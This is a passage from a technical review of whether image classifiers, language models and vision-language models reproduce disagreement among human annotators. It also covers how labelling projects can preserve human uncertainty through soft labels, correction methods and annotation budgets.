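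After further training on judgements from a model that imitates people, the correlations for very different categories rose to between 0.48 and 0.51. So the models could represent this kind of uncertainty but had not learned it from their original training. Response time is only a stand-in for disagreement, and picking the odd one out is a different task from naming an object, so these correlations are weaker evidence about labelling than the FER+ results.

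Training a network to model images as well as classify them can also help. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of one design to classify CIFAR-10 images, to model what such images look like, or to do a mixture of both. The mixture came closest to the human votes in CIFAR-10H. The researchers measured closeness with cross-entropy, which depends on how much doubt a network expresses as well as how it ranks images by doubt, so this result doesn't show whether the ranking improved.

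### What turns up among the least confident labels

Labelling projects mostly use confidence to choose images for review, so the top of the entropy ranking matters most to them. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* reports that only 18 of the 300 highest-entropy MNIST test digits looked possibly ambiguous, which is discouraging for this use.

A low yield doesn't prove that the ranking is bad, however, because MNIST has few ambiguous digits. If there were 50 among the 10,000 test images, a random 300 would contain one or two, so a list with 18 would be about twelve times better than chance. But a project that reviewed only its least confident labels would miss the other 32.

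## Do language models and vision-language models reproduce disagreement among annotators?

Language models and vision-language models can label material from written instructions alone, which is useful for projects that have no labelled examples yet. Most of the evidence on whether they reproduce disagreement among annotators comes from text. Only a few studies have compared the label distributions of vision-language models with people's on the same images, and these concern facial expressions and statements about photographs, not the naming of ambiguous objects.

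### Photographs and captions

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) asked five people whether a photograph showed a statement to be true, showed it to be false or left the question open. The same five had already judged the statement against a written caption of the photograph. The researchers then gave 225 of these photograph-statement pairs to 13 vision-language models as multiple-choice questions, and used the probabilities of the three answer letters as each model's soft label.

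| | Caption | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Items on which all five people agreed | 47% | 41% |
| Models' agreement with the majority | 70–91% | 45–62% |
| Average total variation distance from people's votes | 0.19–0.34 | 0.39–0.56 |
| Median rank correlation between model entropy and human uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The models did badly on photographs largely because they missed contradictions. Where most people said the photograph showed the statement to be false, the models agreed in only 4–42% of cases. When a model gives the wrong label the highest probability, its whole distribution moves away from people's votes. Missed contradictions don't explain everything, because even on photographs that most people thought left the question open, every model was further from people's votes than on the matching captions.

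The correlations are low partly because a panel of five gives only a rough measure of disagreement. The same people judged the captions and the photographs, so panel size can't explain why the results were worse for the photographs. With 225 items, the difference between 0.24 and 0.15 could be chance. The difference in distance is much larger and holds for all 13 models.

These items are harder than usual. The team started from statements whose original label was "open" and balanced the set so that photographs would settle about two-thirds of them, one way or the other. Apart from what they see in a picture, people also differ over what it takes for the picture to rule a statement out. When they split three to two over a photograph, their average confidence was still 4.8 on a scale of 1 to 6, compared with 5.4 when they all agreed, so many of them were evidently fairly sure of different answers.

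### Facial expressions

Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used larger panels in *Chehre*. They filmed people acting out emojis, transferred the movements to synthetic faces, and collected about 30 judgements for each of 2,111 videos. Annotators rated how well each of up to six words matched the expression, from 0 (no match) to 3 (perfect match), and picked the best one. Agreement on the best word was low (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.31). The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the word with the highest average rating for only 44% of the videos.

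The team then tested whether five of the models could reproduce the spread of ratings on the 300 videos people disagreed about most and the 300 they disagreed about least. It collected 25 sets of ratings per video, either by sampling repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 or by using 25 personas, such as someone "very friendly towards people" and submissive, with the randomness turned off. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' ratings and people's on the most divisive videos.

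| Model | Single answer | 25 samples | 25 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

Two samples of this size from the same distribution would differ by only about 0.03 or 0.04, so even a difference of 0.14 is a real mismatch. It is still much better than a single answer, which can't show any spread.

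Qwen2.5-Omni may have scored low because it scattered its ratings by a similar amount on every video, not because it recognises which faces are ambiguous. Its divergence on the least divisive videos was almost the same, at 0.15. It was also worse than GPT-5.6-Terra with personas at finding the top word on the divisive videos (37% against 44%). A rank correlation between the models' spread and people's would settle the question, but the comparison doesn't include one.

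Personas worked better than sampling for GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini on every measure of the distribution. However, the personas did not describe the real annotators, who were mostly students aged about 20. The personas may have helped only by adding variety to answers that were too uniform.

### Ducks, rabbits and single answers

People usually report seeing one animal at a time in the duck–rabbit drawing. Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026), in *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, found the same in five versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They measured the probability that the model's next word would refer to a bird or to a rabbit. Turning the drawing slightly or adding a hint to the prompt was enough to reverse which animal was more likely. A red circle near the beak or the rabbit's mouth shifted the probabilities in the expected direction.

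The famous duck-rabbit drawing might have been in the training data, so the team also generated 50 new pictures meant to look like a duck one way up and a rabbit after a quarter turn. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of them produced a clear reversal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version reported in most detail, answers naming more than one animal received only about 10% of the probability, even at the angle where the two readings were balanced. Such answers received at least 98% for pictures of a duck beside a rabbit.

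A project that keeps only the model's written answer would therefore lose the second reading, although the token probabilities still contain it. It is unknown whether those probabilities match the share of people who see each animal, because Takatsuki and colleagues compared their results with published findings about human perception and did not collect votes on the same pictures.

*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of how image generators work internally, used a vision-language model to label generated pictures. In four of five experiments with three annotators, the model agreed with an individual annotator about as often as two annotators agreed with each other, but this result is less reassuring than it looks.

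This is good evidence about hard labels, but a model can agree with people as often as they agree with each other even if its output shows no uncertainty. If 70% of people read a digit as a 4 and 30% as a 9, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always labels it a 4 agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time.

### Why text is indirect evidence

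Studies of text are larger, but people disagree about text for reasons that may matter little when they label an image of a digit. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the item, the task and the annotator. For instance, people's political and racial attitudes correlate with how they rate toxic language. The survey also cites a finding that annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

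*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of disagreement caused by confusion about the task. Many chatbot safety datasets show annotators both a user's request and the chatbot's reply but record a single label. Some annotators judge the reply alone, as instructed, and others judge the whole exchange. A model could fail to reproduce this kind of disagreement and still be good at recognising ambiguous pictures, or the reverse.

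### Emotions in Reddit comments

The most detailed comparison is the emotion study by Inoshita and colleagues, who collected 640,000 responses from four language models. Half the responses concern 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, which people had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", and half concern 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, which people had rated on numerical scales. The models received instructions but no examples. The team compared them with RoBERTa, a much smaller model already trained on GoEmotions labels.

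| Model | Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's labels | Rank correlation of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 |

The divergence here uses base-2 logarithms, so its maximum is 1. Part of every score is noise from the small panels, because only three to five people labelled each comment. If the population would divide evenly among four emotions for a comment, a model that gave exactly those probabilities would still have an expected divergence of about 0.27 from the votes of three people. This noise could account for much of RoBERTa's 0.30, and it also lowers all the correlations.

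The four language models did much worse than RoBERTa even on comments where all the annotators chose the same emotion. Their divergence on those comments was between 0.31 and 0.56, while RoBERTa's was 0.10. Much of the gap therefore arises on comments that people find clear, so small panels can't explain it. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku and Llama chose disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points too often.

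The prompt's instruction to select every emotion that applied may have contributed to the divergence. If every annotator labels a comment "joy" and a model answers "joy" and "admiration", the divergence is 0.31. A divergence of that size could arise because annotators and models list different numbers of emotions, even if they interpret the comment the same way.

The same instruction makes the entropies hard to interpret. A single reply that lists two emotions has an entropy above zero even if the model would give the same reply every time. For GPT-5.4-mini, the correlation with human entropy was 0.22 at a temperature of 0, where replies should barely vary, and 0.21 at a temperature of 1. Its weak match with people must therefore come almost entirely from how many emotions it lists for each comment. For Qwen3-8B, the correlation rose from 0.11 to 0.21 over the same range, so variation between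 replies did improve the match.

RoBERTa has an advantage because it learned from the same dataset's annotators, and the advantage is larger if some of the 2,000 comments were also in its training set. Still, the comparison shows that a small model with suitable human labels can do better than larger models without them. It doesn't show that every large language model would do this badly, because the two commercial models were the small versions in their families and the two open ones had only 8 billion parameters.

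How closely the models match people also depends on the emotion. Across comments, the correlation between the share of people and the share of model answers choosing gratitude was between 0.63 and 0.76. For realisation (the feeling of suddenly understanding something), it was between 0.06 and 0.18. Inoshita and colleagues scored each emotion by how openly its vocabulary signals it, as "thanks" signals gratitude. This score had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the models' success. Images have no such vocabulary, so a labelling project can't use this finding to decide which pictures are safe to leave to a model.

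Qwen3-8B had the lowest divergence of the four models but was barely better than the others at ranking comments by uncertainty. It often answered "neutral", which avoids large errors. On EmoBank, it also had the smallest average error, and its ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. Its ratings of how pleasant a sentence was had a correlation of 0.49 with people's ratings, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5.4-mini.

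### How much correction helps

Inoshita and colleagues tried three corrections on the GoEmotions labels: temperature scaling, bias correction and isotonic regression. They fitted each on four-fifths of the comments and tested it on the rest. Bias correction subtracted each emotion's average excess, so if a model overused disapproval, its share of disapproval would be lowered by the same amount on every comment. Isotonic regression learned a separate curve for each emotion to convert the model's share into the expected human share. The only restriction was that the expected human share could not fall as the model's share rose.

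Isotonic regression was the best correction for three models, reducing the divergence by 12% for GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku and by 14% for Llama, to about 0.5 for each. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the divergence from 0.45 to 0.47. Temperature scaling worked best for that model, but reduced the divergence by less than 1%.

These gains are modest because none of the corrections can distinguish between two comments that a model labels identically, even if people agree about one and disagree about the other. The corrections also need human labels, in this case for 1,600 comments. A project with those labels could train a model on them instead, although 1,600 comments may be too few for it to match RoBERTa.

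### A more favourable result from political texts

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) reaches a much more positive conclusion. The three researchers took one yes-or-no labelling task from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. They and 13 language models each labelled all the texts independently, using the same written rules.

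In the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most with one another, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61. The models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding Mistral 7B, the oldest model. In the other seven tasks, the researchers' agreement was 0.28, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. "Observational equivalence" means that the models look like additional human coders when judged by agreement alone.

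The models also agreed least with people on the texts that people disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues set one researcher's label aside and checked whether the other two researchers agreed with each other. When they did, the models matched the set-aside label 89% of the time in the more reliable tasks and 81% in the others. When they didn't, the figures fell to 66% and 65%.

This drop is weak evidence about whether models detect ambiguity. When two people disagree about a yes-or-no question, a third person's answer is hard to predict, so even a model that gave the majority reading of every text with complete certainty would show the same drop.

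A second result is better evidence. Two randomly drawn models disagreed about 25% of the time on texts that split the researchers, compared with roughly 8% on texts where the researchers were unanimous. For most models, small changes to the prompt also altered the answer more often on the split texts.

Nakamura and colleagues then gave 165 online workers the ten texts per task that the models agreed on most and the ten they agreed on least. These workers had played no part in the original comparison, but they also disagreed more about the texts the models agreed on least. Using only the two extremes makes the difference look larger than it would be across all the texts.

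Some of this disagreement came from unclear instructions. For one task, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, which raised their own agreement from 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also improved, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B got worse with the longer instructions.

### Disagreement between models and variation within one

Nakamura and colleagues mainly compared different models, whereas Inoshita and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly. These measurements can give opposite results because, as with the networks behind Ambiguous-MNIST, models can each be certain but contradict one another, or they can all share the same uncertainty. Sampling one model repeatedly misses the disagreement between models, and comparing the models' most likely answers misses the uncertainty they share.

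Differences between models reflect their training data, design and ability. Models can disagree about a hard but unambiguous text because the weaker ones get it wrong. Repeated sampling reflects the probabilities of a single model, and doesn't reveal mistakes the model makes consistently. Nakamura and colleagues report that repeated runs of one model can also help identify ambiguous texts, but that their usefulness varies.

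This probably explains only part of the conflict, since counting votes across models worked no better than a good single model's entropy in Singh and Pakrashi's photograph study. The political tasks were also easier, with two possible answers instead of 28 and the same detailed rules for people and models. The pool also included larger models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

The two results may also conflict less than they appear to, because they use different statistics. A threefold difference between groups, like the one on political texts, can occur alongside a weak ranking of individual items, as it did for Singh and Pakrashi's classifiers. Running the 13 models on the Reddit comments and calculating both statistics would show how much the results conflict.

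### Reasoning, training and model size

Reasoning before answering does not always help a model predict disagreement among annotators. Ni and colleagues compared kinds of reasoning across 60 experimental set-ups. Reasoning learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers, made predictions worse. Instructing models to reason step by step improved predictions when the models had been trained on human feedback but not with verifiable rewards.

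The first result likely arises because verifiable rewards favour settling on one correct answer. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide related evidence from ChaosNLI, which has 100 votes per sentence pair and therefore little noise in its human label distributions. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write out a probability for each answer, and varied the reward. The table reports the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence used in the emotion study, so its values look larger than they would on that study's scale.

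| Training target | Distance from people's votes | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.38 | 60% |
| Majority label | 0.48 | 70% |
| Share of votes for each answer | 0.19 | 74% |
| Share of votes, with more weight on divisive items | 0.18 | 77% |

Training on majority labels improved prediction of the top class but moved the predicted probabilities further from people's votes. Training on the full distribution of votes improved both. On a set of emotional speech recordings, majority labels did reduce the distance from people's votes, from 0.64 to 0.58, but training on the full distribution reduced it further, to 0.54.

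Size is a poor guide to which model will match people. In the photograph study by Riedler and colleagues, the 2-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 was closer to people's votes than the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, with a total variation distance of 0.39 compared with 0.48. Among the Gemma models, the middle-sized version was closest to people, slightly ahead of the largest, and the smallest was furthest away. On the Reddit comments, the open 8-billion-parameter models did at least as well as the commercial ones. Much larger models may still have an advantage, but these comparisons mostly leave them out.

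### An audit of generated course reviews

Language models can also write items to fit a given label. Aperstein and Apartsin (2026) created 10,000 student course reviews this way for *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*. For each review, a program drew one to three topics and a sentiment for each, such as "workload: negative". A small language model, GPT-5-nano, then wrote a review to match. The label records what the model was told to write, much as an MNIST label records which digit the writer meant.

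The text of the reviews often did not match their labels. GPT-5.2, instructed to be strict, checked 501 topic labels in 250 reviews and found the topic in the text for 77% of them, but the stated sentiment for only 42%. A more lenient model checked all 10,000 reviews and found that, on average, 58% of a review's labels had the right sentiment.

The strict figure probably understates the quality of the labels. On real student reviews that people had labelled, the automatic audit accepted only 69% of the correct labels. It did reject 89% of the labels whose sentiment the researchers had reversed. Three annotators checked 610 topic labels in 300 of the generated reviews, and confirmed the declared topics more often when the audit score was higher.

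The score was useful for choosing training data. Models trained on the lowest-scoring quarter of the corpus had about twice the sentiment error on real reviews as models trained on the whole corpus (a mean squared error of 0.71 against 0.35).

All of these checks test whether a label is correct, not whether it expresses uncertainty. "Workload: negative" is a hard label, so even if every review matched its label, the corpus wouldn't show which reviews readers would interpret differently. A mismatch doesn't reveal ambiguity either, because a review labelled "negative" can clearly praise the workload. The three annotators' separate answers could show where readers disagree, but the audit reduces them to a majority vote, and the generator supplies no probabilities to compare them with.

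## How can an automated labelling project keep human uncertainty in its labels?

A project that stores one model-generated class per image keeps no record of which images people would disagree about. A network trained on those labels can then become confident about images that divide people. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on hard labels were far more confident in their wrong answers than networks trained on human soft labels, and only slightly more confident in their right ones. Human review doesn't necessarily catch the problem, because projects usually review the labels with the lowest model confidence, and a model can have high confidence on an image that people dispute. Testing may not catch it either, because if the test labels come from the labelling model, a new network scores well by reproducing that model's mistakes, as LeNet did with the synthetic digit labels.

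All the remedies require some human judgements. A project can use these judgements to train its final classifier, to train a labelling model, or to correct the figures it publishes.

### Training on people's votes

The simplest remedy is to train on human soft labels. For image classifiers, this approach goes back to Peterson and colleagues, who collected the CIFAR-10H votes for it in 2019. Across eight network designs, training on the votes instead of ordinary labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less typical pictures, such as zebras labelled as horses. It also made the networks about 5% better at identifying people's second choice.

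Singh and colleagues looked more closely at uncertainty, using 1,103 CIFAR-10H photographs spread across the range of human entropy, the sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, and POPQUORN, a set of texts that people had rated for politeness. A pretrained network converted each item into a list of numbers, and they trained only a small classifier on these lists, once with majority labels and once with vote shares.

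| Dataset | Answers per item | KL divergence from votes, trained on majority labels | KL divergence from votes, trained on vote shares | Rise in entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 50 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 40% (0.35 to 0.49) |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 119% (0.13 to 0.28) |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 24% |

KL divergence fell by an average of 20% across the three datasets, not the 32% that the paper reports. It fell by 32% for the photographs, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for POPQUORN. The correlation between the classifiers' entropy and people's rose by 61% on average, mostly because the ChaosNLI correlation started so low. In absolute terms, it rose by about 0.15 on both ChaosNLI and the photographs. Accuracy stayed the same on two datasets and rose by 3.6 percentage points on ChaosNLI. The benefit is smaller than the headline figures suggest, but it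 appears on all three datasets, including the one with only about seven answers per item.

Some of this benefit could come from softer labels in general, since label smoothing did nearly as well as human labels in the CIFAR-10S experiments. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh ran a better test on CIFAR-10H because they also measured whether each network's entropy ranked the images in the same order as people's.

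| Training labels | Loss against human votes | Rank correlation of entropies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.29 | 85.7% |
| Label smoothing | 0.63 | 0.21 | 85.9% |
| Mixup | 0.55 | 0.25 | 88.2% |
| Human soft labels | 0.51 | 0.39 | 86.9% |
| Hard labels drawn from the votes | 0.51 | 0.39 | 87.0% |

Smoothing and mixup reduced the loss but made the ranking worse. Only the human votes improved both. A project that needs only the right top class might reasonably choose mixup, which had the highest accuracy, but it would get less information about which images people dispute.

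The last two rows show that the format of the labels hardly matters when there are about 50 votes per image. With fewer votes, hard labels may work slightly better. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated smaller panels and compared soft labels with a method that trains on one vote per image in each pass through the data, in shuffled order. An image with the votes 4, 4, 9, 4 and 4 would be labelled 9 in one pass out of five. With five votes per image, this method had a loss of 0.565, against 0.586 for soft labels. With ten votes, the losses were 0.537 and 0.579.

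Three versions of hard-label training beat soft labels at all four panel sizes. Each comparison used only five runs, too few for any single result to remain significant after correction for multiple tests. A likely explanation is that a soft label based on five votes is a poor estimate, and the changing hard labels keep the network from fitting that estimate too closely. Projects should store the individual votes either way, since soft labels can be computed from them later.

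### Teaching a model to label the rest

A project with millions of images can't collect votes on all of them, but it can train a model on a human sample and use it to label the rest. Galaxy Zoo did this with volunteers' votes. AligNet, the dataset that Muttenthaler and colleagues generated for their odd-one-out experiments, is the strongest case for generated labels because they also tested the method on new people and new photographs.

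The human sample was THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million answers from 12,340 people. For each answer, a person picked the odd one out of three objects, and so also identified the two most alike. The collection's 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, and the answers cover less than half a percent of them. Hardly any set has enough answers to show how people's choices are split.

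The team therefore estimated people's uncertainty with a statistical model called VICE, which gives each object a position on multiple scales and records how uncertain that position is. For each set of three objects, the team drew 50 versions of the positions, calculated how likely people were to judge each pair the most alike, and averaged the results. This can work with few answers per set because each object appears in about 7,600 answers.

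Next, the team took SigLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and adjusted it to reproduce these probabilities. SigLIP describes each image with 1,152 numbers. The adjustment is a single linear transformation of those numbers, with a penalty for disturbing the similarities SigLIP had already learned. If S is the similarity between two adjusted descriptions, the probability that images a and b are the most alike of a, b and c is:

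P(a, b) = exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)]

For example, similarities of 2, 1 and 0 give a soft label of 0.67/0.24/0.09. The adjustment raised SigLIP's agreement with individual human choices on THINGS from 44% to 62%, out of a best achievable score of about 67%.

This adjusted model, the teacher, then labelled 10 million sets of three ImageNet photographs. The team fine-tuned several other vision models on the soft labels and compared their choices with those of 473 new participants, five of whom judged each set. The table shows how often the models chose the same image as the majority of those five. The third column gives results for control models that learned from SigLIP without the human adjustment.

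| Images in the set | Before fine-tuning | Labels from unadjusted SigLIP | AligNet labels | One person against the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three very different categories | 35–57% | 49–59% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All from one category | 41–63% | 55–60% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one class, one from another | 70–94% | 88–93% | 93–94% | 89% |

The control gives good evidence that the human answers mattered. Learning from SigLIP alone helped many of the models, but AligNet labels gave better results, especially for very different categories. Muttenthaler and colleagues also looked at cases where a model trained on AligNet and one with no human adjustment gave different answers. Every participant agreed more often with the AligNet model.

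Some AligNet scores are higher than the human scores, but this doesn't mean the models judge similarity better than people do. The human score measures how often one person agrees with the majority of four others, while the models' score measures how often a model agrees with the majority of all five. Suppose 70% of people would choose one image and 30% another. A person would match the majority of four others about 61% of the time, counting half of the ties. A model that always chose the more popular image would match the majority of five about 84% of the time.

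The evidence that the models learned people's uncertainty is less direct, because it comes from response times. After training on AligNet, the models' entropy had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with these times for very different categories, although a supplement by Muttenthaler and colleagues gives a figure closer to 0.4. Training on labels from unadjusted SigLIP improved the correlation less. The response times had a correlation of only 0.33 to 0.44 with how much the five participants disagreed.

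AligNet also doesn't supply the kind of label most projects need. Its soft labels describe which of three images is the odd one out, whereas a digit-reading project needs labels that show how many people would read an image as a 4. Unlike the Ambiguous-MNIST classifiers, AligNet's teacher learned from people's judgements of images. The same approach may work for class labels, since one digit classifier's entropy correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after training on people's answers.

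The human sample contained nearly half as many answers as there were generated labels, but the teacher can label any number of further sets without more human answers. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that judgements may differ between individuals and cultures, and that copying people includes copying their mistakes. A project that uses this method should keep part of its human sample out of the teacher's training and check the generated labels against it.

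### Correcting the final figures

Some projects only need accurate statistics about a whole collection. They can keep the model's labels and use a human-coded sample to estimate and remove the model's average error.

Suppose a project has 100,000 images of digits and wants to estimate how often people would read them as 9s. The model gives 9 an average probability of 12% across the collection. The project picks 1,000 images at random and asks one person to read each. 15% of the answers are 9, while the model's average probability for the same images is 12.5%. The model is 2.5 percentage points too low on the sample, and adding this to 12% gives a corrected estimate of 14.5% for the whole collection.

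Design-based supervised learning applies this correction image by image, which also allows for more complicated analyses and for samples in which some images had a higher chance of selection:

corrected value = prediction + (R / π) × (human label − prediction)

R is 1 if a person labelled the image and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the project would select it for human labelling. The method first trains a small model on the human-coded sample, then makes each prediction with a version of that model trained without the image's own human label. A related method, prediction-powered inference, uses the labelling model's output as the prediction.

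The corrected values are useful only when combined across images. If the predicted probability of a 9 is 0.6, a person answers 9, and the image had a 10% chance of selection, the corrected value is 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 = 4.6, which can't be a probability. For an image that nobody labelled, the value is just the prediction. The errors balance out over the collection, but the method doesn't show which digits people would dispute.

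The labelling model's probabilities can be valuable even if they don't match people's votes. *Beyond Hard Labels* compared using the probabilities with using only the most likely class, for three language models on three collections of text. Without a human sample, the probabilities gave more accurate statistics in only five of the nine comparisons. When a human sample was used to correct the statistics, the probabilities were better in all nine, by 3–21% with prediction-powered inference and 0.6–4% with design-based supervised learning. Keeping the probabilities also reduced the number of human judgements needed for the same accuracy by 6–12% in two of the text collections, and by less in the third. Even these small savings are worthwhile, because storing the probabilities takes almost no resources.

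The standard method treats every human label in the sample as correct. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) show what can happen when some labels are wrong. They simulated 50,000 items, with two error-prone coders labelling a random 10%, and estimated a relationship whose true strength was 1. Estimates that relied on the model alone, on one coder, or on the two coders' combined label were too low by 0.41 to 0.85, and their 95% confidence intervals never contained the true value. Combining the two coders' labels didn't help much because both tended to make mistakes on the same difficult items.

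Chew and Williams propose having an expert decide the label for some of the items that coders have labelled. One correction uses the expert's decisions to adjust the coders' labels, and a second uses the adjusted labels to correct the model's. This removed the bias. It also reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone, except when the coders' labels contained too little information to help. They suggest having coders label 10–20% of the items and an expert decide 10–25% of those. The expert should see a larger share of the items the coders disagreed on, but also some they agreed on, because coders can make the same mistake. The project must also record each item's chance of selection.

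This extension suits tasks with an agreed procedure for finding the right answer. For the digit that could be a 4 or a 9, an expert's decision would remove the disagreement that the project wants to record. If the goal is to estimate how people read the digits, the project doesn't need an expert, because a randomly chosen person's answer is already an unbiased sample of those readings.

The same correction can estimate how much people disagree. The project asks two people about each sampled image and records a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they agree. The average is an unbiased estimate of how often two people would disagree, whereas the average entropy of small panels' labels underestimates the true entropy. For an image with a soft label h, the model's predicted probability of disagreement is 1 − Σ hᵢ².

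### More people or more images?

Peterson and colleagues collected about 51 answers per image for CIFAR-10H, and Pavlovic and colleagues used about six annotators per image for their digits. Counting the whole session, CIFAR-10H took about 4.5 seconds per answer, or 230 seconds per image. The digits took about 12.5 seconds per annotator, or 75 seconds per image. The digit study used about an eighth as many people per image but a third as much time, because each annotator answered ten questions about each image.

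For training, five or six answers seem to provide most of the benefit. In Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's simulation, replacing majority labels with soft labels based on five votes reduced loss about two-thirds as much as using all the votes did. Results for larger panels were erratic, and soft labels did worse with 50 simulated votes than with 25, so we can't tell from this experiment exactly where extra votes stop being useful.

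With a fixed budget, collecting more answers per image means labelling fewer images, and the better choice depends on what the labels are for. Schmarje and colleagues measure the budget as the number of answers per image multiplied by the share of images that people label, so ten answers per image on a tenth of the images use the same budget as one answer on every image.

For an average over the whole collection, one answer per image is best. If a project collects N answers in total, with m per image, the variance of the average is:

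variance = (mB + W) / N

B is how much the true vote share varies between images, and W is how much individual answers vary on the same image. If the total number of answers is fixed, increasing m, the number of answers per image, always increases the variance because fewer images are labelled. Suppose 10% of all answers are 9s, with B = 0.07 and W = 0.02. With 6,000 answers, the standard error of the estimated share of 9s is about 0.4 percentage points with one answer per image and 0.9 with six.

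However, one answer per image can't show which images people disagree about. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) recommends that people who build evaluation datasets seriously consider using more annotators per item. It also points out that earlier work treated each item's answers as independent, even though most annotators label many items. Someone who reads every open-topped 9 as a 4 will affect the labels of many images in the same way, so it is safer to collect 6,000 answers from 200 people than from ten.

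A sensible plan is to collect five to ten answers per image on a large training set and about 20 on a smaller test set, which was enough to detect large mismatches in ChaosNLI. Some datasets will need more answers than others. In the ten image datasets that Schmarje and colleagues collected, average agreement with the majority ranged from 65% for pictures of pigs to 95% for CIFAR-10H.

A project should collect extra answers for images on which the first few people disagree, and also for a random selection of the images on which they all agree. Collecting them only where people disagree would save money, but small panels often miss a minority reading, and the project would never look again at the images where that happened.

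### A worked check

Suppose a model has labelled 100,000 images, and the project team wants to know whether the model's probabilities match people's answers. The first step is to remove duplicates and make sure the model wasn't trained on any of the test images or close copies of them.

The project then draws two samples. The first is 400 images chosen at random from the whole collection. The second is 200 chosen at random from 5,000 images that seem likely to be doubtful, either because the model's confidence is low or because a second model gives a different label. The first sample is essential because only it can reveal images that people dispute but both models label the same way with high confidence. The second provides more difficult images, but combining the two without adjusting for each image's chance of selection would exaggerate how often people disagree.

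Twenty people label each image, and the project randomly assigns them to two groups of ten. They don't see the model's label or one another's answers, and they can choose "none of these". At the CIFAR-10H rate of 4.5 seconds per answer, the 12,000 answers take 15 hours. At the digit study's hourly pay, that costs about £235 before fees.

The project can now apply the aggregate, top-class, ranking and distribution tests, using the first group's answers as the standard. The second group's score on each test shows how closely people's answers match when the groups differ only in their members.

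Suppose each image has two possible readings. On 80% of the images, 98% of people give the same answer and the rest make a mistake. The other 20% are contested, and people split 70/30 on them. The table shows the expected scores on the random sample for two models and the second group. Both models identify the more popular reading of every image, and their labels contain the right amount of uncertainty overall, but the first model assigns its 70/30 labels to a random 20% of the images.

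| Comparison with the first group | Model with misplaced doubt | Perfect model | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate: how often two answers would differ (11.5% for people) | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Top class: same first choice | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Ranking: rank correlation of entropies | 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Distribution: average total variation distance | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The first model passes the aggregate and top-class tests because it does as well as the second group or better on both. It fails the ranking test, so its uncertainty is useless for finding contested images. With 400 images, chance would typically move the ranking correlation by only about 0.05, so this failure would be obvious.

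The second group's scores are a practical ceiling, but a perfect model can exceed them because its probabilities don't contain the sampling noise found in both groups' answers. As a rule of thumb, the highest correlation a model can reach is the square root of the correlation between the two groups, here √0.60 = 0.77. A model that matches the second group's scores on all four tests predicts the first group's answers about as well as ten more people would. A model that scores 0.50 on the ranking test is much closer to human performance than a comparison with a maximum of 1 would suggest.

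A project can also use the samples to estimate how many contested images a review queue misses. With 20 answers per image, counting an image as contested if at least four people dissent would catch 89% of the contested images in this example and almost none of the clear ones. A queue of the 5,000 flagged images would look efficient if 60% of them were contested, but it would miss about 17,000 of the roughly 20,000 contested images in the collection.

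The right response depends on which test the model fails. If it ranks the images well but is too confident overall, the project can fit a temperature on half of the human sample and test it on the other half. If it fails the ranking test, changing the temperature won't help much, and the project needs to train the model on more human votes. The project should then repeat the check on new images, because a model trained on the first sample's votes would score misleadingly well on that sample.
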